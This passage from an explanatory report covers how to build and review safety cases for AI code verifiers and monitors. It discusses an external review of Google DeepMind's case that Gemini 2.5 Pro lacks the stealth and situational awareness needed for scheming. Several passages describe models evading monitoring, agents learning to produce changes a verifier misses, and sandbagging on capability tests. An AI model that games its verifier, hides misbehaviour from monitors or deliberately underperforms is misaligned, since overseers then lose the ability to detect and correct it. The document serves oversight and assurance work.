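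A new agent is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because the verifier stays the same. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's account of how it measured the drop in monitorability from earlier models to GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the monitor had access to the model's inputs and reasoning but not its actions. OpenAI tested the model both with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. A company whose verifier relies on an agent's reasoning could run a similar test before each upgrade.

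Training the agent can also invalidate earlier tests of the verifier. If the company rewards the agent for passing the verifier, the agent may learn to produce changes whose faults the verifier misses, while its safety record appears to improve. A published method for evading the verifier is also a reason to retest it, even if nothing inside the company has changed.

If another firm supplies the verifier's model, the company can ask for a fixed version and record the version number with every verdict. It can also run the same few hundred test cases every night and compare the results with earlier ones. The verdicts will vary a little by chance, but a sudden shift would suggest that the model has changed. Engineers should keep these cases separate from the ones they use for revalidation.

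## Reviewing the finished case

Before the code agent starts work, and again after any change that calls for a new test, someone other than the author has to judge whether the safety case supports the decision. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the author sets out to show that the system is safe and tends to find evidence that it is. They recommend something like a trial, with critics whose job is to find faults. The team criticises its own case first, then colleagues who didn't work on it, then outsiders, and the author revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

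### An order of work

A reviewer could check the case for the code verifier in six steps. At each step, a particular sign suggests that the author has assumed the verifier's limits instead of showing them.

1. Check the claim's wording. It should give a miss rate, a false-alarm rate, a configuration and the kind of agent the verifier faces. A claim about "all changes" is suspicious if engineers tested only application code.
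2. Find what the case rests on. The reviewer supposes that the verifier passes everything, then works through the argument again. If the conclusion no longer follows, the case depends on the verifier, even if the author calls it "an extra layer".
3. List the defeaters. An author who has thought only about the verifier's known faults will list outages and mislabelled test cases, but no kind of change that the tests left out.
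4. Weigh the evidence. The reviewer should look for a miss rate on planted changes that turns up further along as the miss rate on the agent's own changes, with no evidence that the result transfers.
5. State the remaining doubt. Here the sign is an outside share that the author calls "small" without having counted any harmful cases.
6. Decide whether to accept the case, reject it or allow a narrower use. A condition such as "we will suspend merging if the verifier reports a problem" relies on the verifier to notice its own misses.

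The checks that take little effort come first because a case that fails one may not need the rest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that, with closer contact with the developer, the reviewers could have rejected the case over faults they found very early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

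That review, published in April 2026, took six people about a day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used the Assurance 2.0 method. To avoid groupthink, each person read the case alone before the group discussed it. The members with the most experience of AI and safety assurance spotted many of the main problems on this first reading.

The case concerned Google DeepMind's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth matching that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and what setting it is in. The company then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked them.

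The need for such exceptional stealth rested on a premise about oversight. If people under the company's default oversight can't cause severe harm, an AI under comparable oversight would have to be stealthier than almost all of them to do so. But Google DeepMind didn't describe that oversight in operational terms. The reviewers couldn't tell which teams would use the model, who would check its work, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The case labelled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. As with the untested verifier in the running example, the argument depended on the oversight succeeding, but nobody had stated how often it did.

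The reviewers also offered counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is enough to refute the premise as worded.

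The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

The code verifier shows how one result can support two claims unequally. Reviewers ask whether the evidence would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the verifier catches all 299 planted changes. A verifier that misses 0.1% of such changes would catch them all 74% of the time, while one that misses 5% would do so about twice in ten million attempts. The result is therefore overwhelming evidence for the lower miss rate over the higher one on changes like those planted. But a verifier that misses 0.1% of planted changes and half of the agent's subtler ones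 would also catch all 299 about 74% of the time, so reviewers can't tell from this result whether the verifier is good at catching the subtler changes too.

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment:

- The tests are not enough to show that the model lacks the abilities. Google DeepMind offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The situational-awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.
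- Human oversight may be much weaker against an AI than against employees. AI systems work faster and produce more than people can review, and many copies can fail in the same way at once. Reviewers also tire of alerts and come to trust the automation.
- Testing the product can't replace assurance about how the company developed it and how the organisation manages risk, which aviation and nuclear power also require.

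Requiring proof that a model isn't sandbagging seems too strict, since nobody yet has a reliable way to provide it and the requirement would count against almost any inability case. The objection about oversight is easier to act on, because a company can describe and measure its own checks.

Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers describe their work as a first response, not a full exchange. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of the gaps matter less. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and the company's decision to release the tests, and they attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field.

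Timing is a practical problem. Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover immediate successors of the model within four months, and the review took three months. A company that renews its case for the code agent every quarter would need a much faster review, or one that starts while engineers are still designing the tests.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who has doubts about a case needs some way to express how serious they are. One difficulty is that a case can involve two different probabilities. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast: "sunny tomorrow" is the claim, and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times in 20 is the confidence in it. A safety case might claim that the chance of unacceptable harm is at most p, and the reviewer might have confidence c that the argument for this holds. If the argument fails, the chance of harm could be anything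 up to 100%, so

chance of harm ≤ cp + (1 − c).

With p at 1% and c at 90%, the bound is 10.9%. Reducing p to 0.1% would lower the bound only to about 10.1%, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. An author who refines the claimed number but leaves a weak step in the argument will therefore barely lower the bound.

Confidence also shrinks as the reviewer combines the sub-claims. In their seven-day cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues assume confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, multiplying these gives 43% confidence in the whole. Without that assumption, the doubts (40%, 10% and 20%) could add up to 70%, so the reviewer can be sure of only 30%.

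Barrett and colleagues think such figures can help identify which doubts matter most, compare two arguments, and judge when a developer has done enough work. But they found the numbers hard to justify, and thought the process of producing them improved the case more than the numbers themselves did. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case declined to publish point estimates because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective and their pieces of evidence overlapped too much to combine.

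Barrett and colleagues hoped that their panel of language models would make the estimates less dependent on individual judgement, and ran it ten times to see how much the answers varied. This makes an estimate easier to reproduce but not more accurate, since ten runs can agree closely on a wrong figure if the models share a mistaken assumption. The problem is worse for harms that nobody has foreseen. The example relies on monitoring to detect unknown kinds of attack, and they point out that any doubt about the monitoring then calls for a risk assessment of attacks that nobody can describe. They suggest relying more on resilience in such cases.

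Assurance 2.0 also has a way to record doubt without a number. If investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a defeater, the claim it attacks is "unsupported", and so is every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top of the case. For the code verifier, it seems best to use numbers for what engineers measured and this label for what they didn't. Engineers can measure a miss rate, such as "at most 0.5% in application code, with 95% confidence". If nobody has evidence that the planted changes resemble the agent's real ones, "80% confident that they do" is a guess, and multiplying the two would make the guess look measured.

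### Keeping a record of each doubt

A doubt can disappear from a case when staff leave or a new version replaces the old one. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, which they turned into a standard card with six questions. A card for the running example might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | Nobody has tested the verifier on release scripts. |
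| When did it arise? | Before deployment, with both systems in their configurations of 1 January. |
| Who raised it? | An outside reviewer who has worked on release systems. |
| Why does it matter? | Release scripts may contain a fifth of all harmful changes, which would allow a miss rate of about 20%. |
| Where does it apply? | To the step from the test result to the overall miss rate. |
| How did the company respond? | It removed the agent's permission to edit release scripts. Some application code can still affect releases. Reopen if the permission returns. |

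The last entry is the most useful to a later reviewer, because it includes the remaining risk and the event that should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping rejected objections and the replies to them, so that the next reviewer can see why the team dismissed them. There is still little evidence that the cards improve reviews. Gohar and colleagues applied them to two case studies and have left user studies for later.

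### When an AI reviews the case

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so a company may want an AI to review them. That AI is then a verifier too, and someone has to ask what it misses.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on four published assurance cases, including those for an infusion pump and part of a self-driving system. They used three instruction styles and four review criteria and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. They had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate recall. Instead, one person rated each review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

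DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 across the three ratings when its instructions included a worked example. Its reviews read well but were less useful than they were informative, with usefulness ratings of around 3 on three of the four criteria. The models also disagreed when scoring the quality of each case. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

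Some of the errors were basic. The infusion pump case used the same label for two claims. Only one lacked supporting evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. All four models overlooked some claims marked as unfinished. They consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels but not all of them, although a short conventional program could find every one.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But a test like this can't measure any model's miss rate unless the cases contain known flaws. Engineers could plant flaws in finished cases, for instance by deleting a side-claim or swapping in a test result from an older configuration.

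Until someone does this, an AI reviewer is much more useful for raising doubts about a case than for approving it. A person can check any flaw it reports, and a false report only wastes time. A report of no flaws is weak evidence if nobody knows how many the AI would have missed, and even weaker if the AI uses the same model as the verifier whose competence the case describes.

### Who can refuse a case

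A review matters only if someone can act on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

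According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

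These are substantial powers, and the written dissent is close to the trial Barrett and colleagues recommend. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

The guidelines also require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This protects against people ignoring alerts, but not against misbehaviour that the monitor misses, since that triggers no alert. To address missed misbehaviour, the guidelines call for monitors with high recall on known types of misbehaviour. As 卜 reports them, they don't specify a recall figure or require developers to establish how monitors perform on other types.

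Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but they depend on the developer for access. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urge the company to keep that promise. OpenAI had just dismissed all three from its safety staff, including one who had co-led its safety case programme. They fear that it will use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. They are parties to the dispute, so their letter is not neutral evidence of what OpenAI intends. Still, a promise of access is easy to narrow, so a safety case should state what the evaluators could see and for how long. Evaluators could then test specific claims about monitoring, such as Apollo's proposed claim that it covers every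 internal setting.

### What the law asks for

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to show where an AI verifier is competent.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A developer could probably meet these requirements by describing its monitors and procedures without giving the monitors' miss rate. The state can seek fines for violations, but it doesn't approve models before release.

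The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to addressing a verifier's limits. Companies that sign it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, state when that explanation would cease to hold, and describe the limitations of their safeguards. An honest description of a monitor would include the kinds of case on which nobody has tested it, but the Code doesn't require a miss rate for each region or a limit on the outside share.

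In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit both laws. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. A safety and security framework hosted by METR (2025) applies safety margins that depend on how uncertain the assessment is, and states that independent outside assessment "may inform decisions". A safety margin makes sense only when there is an estimate to add it to. If nobody has tested the verifier on most of what it will judge, there is no estimate, and the only safe assumption is that it misses everything.

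### How much reliance the evidence can support

The reviewer of the code agent's case must therefore set a stricter standard than the law does. The table again assumes at most 10 harmful changes a quarter, of which an average of 0.1 may get through. Without a limit on the outside share, a good test result justifies no more unreviewed merging than no test at all. Wherever people take over the checking, the case needs evidence of their miss rate too.

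| State of the evidence | Example | What the case can claim | What the company can let the agent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits known by construction | A proof checker confirms that each change keeps the permission check | No passed change removes the check, apart from a stated allowance for flaws in the checker or the statement it proves | Merge changes without human review for that one kind of harm; other kinds need their own evidence |
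| Limits estimated, outside share bounded | The verifier misses at most 0.5% in the tested region, and at most 0.5% of harmful changes fall outside it | The verifier misses at most about 1% of all harmful changes, if the tests resemble real use | Merge passed changes without human review while the configuration stays the same and seeding finds no decline |
| Limits estimated, outside share not bounded | The same test result, but nobody knows what share of harmful changes fall outside the region | A miss rate for the tested kinds of change only, with no limit on the total | Merge only changes that people have reviewed, unless the other safeguards meet the target alone; use the verdicts to decide what people read first |
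| Limits unknown | Nobody has tested the verifier on cases with known answers | Nothing about the miss rate | Submit only the 500 or so changes a quarter that people can review, unless the other safeguards stop 99% of the harm alone; run the verifier as an uncounted extra |
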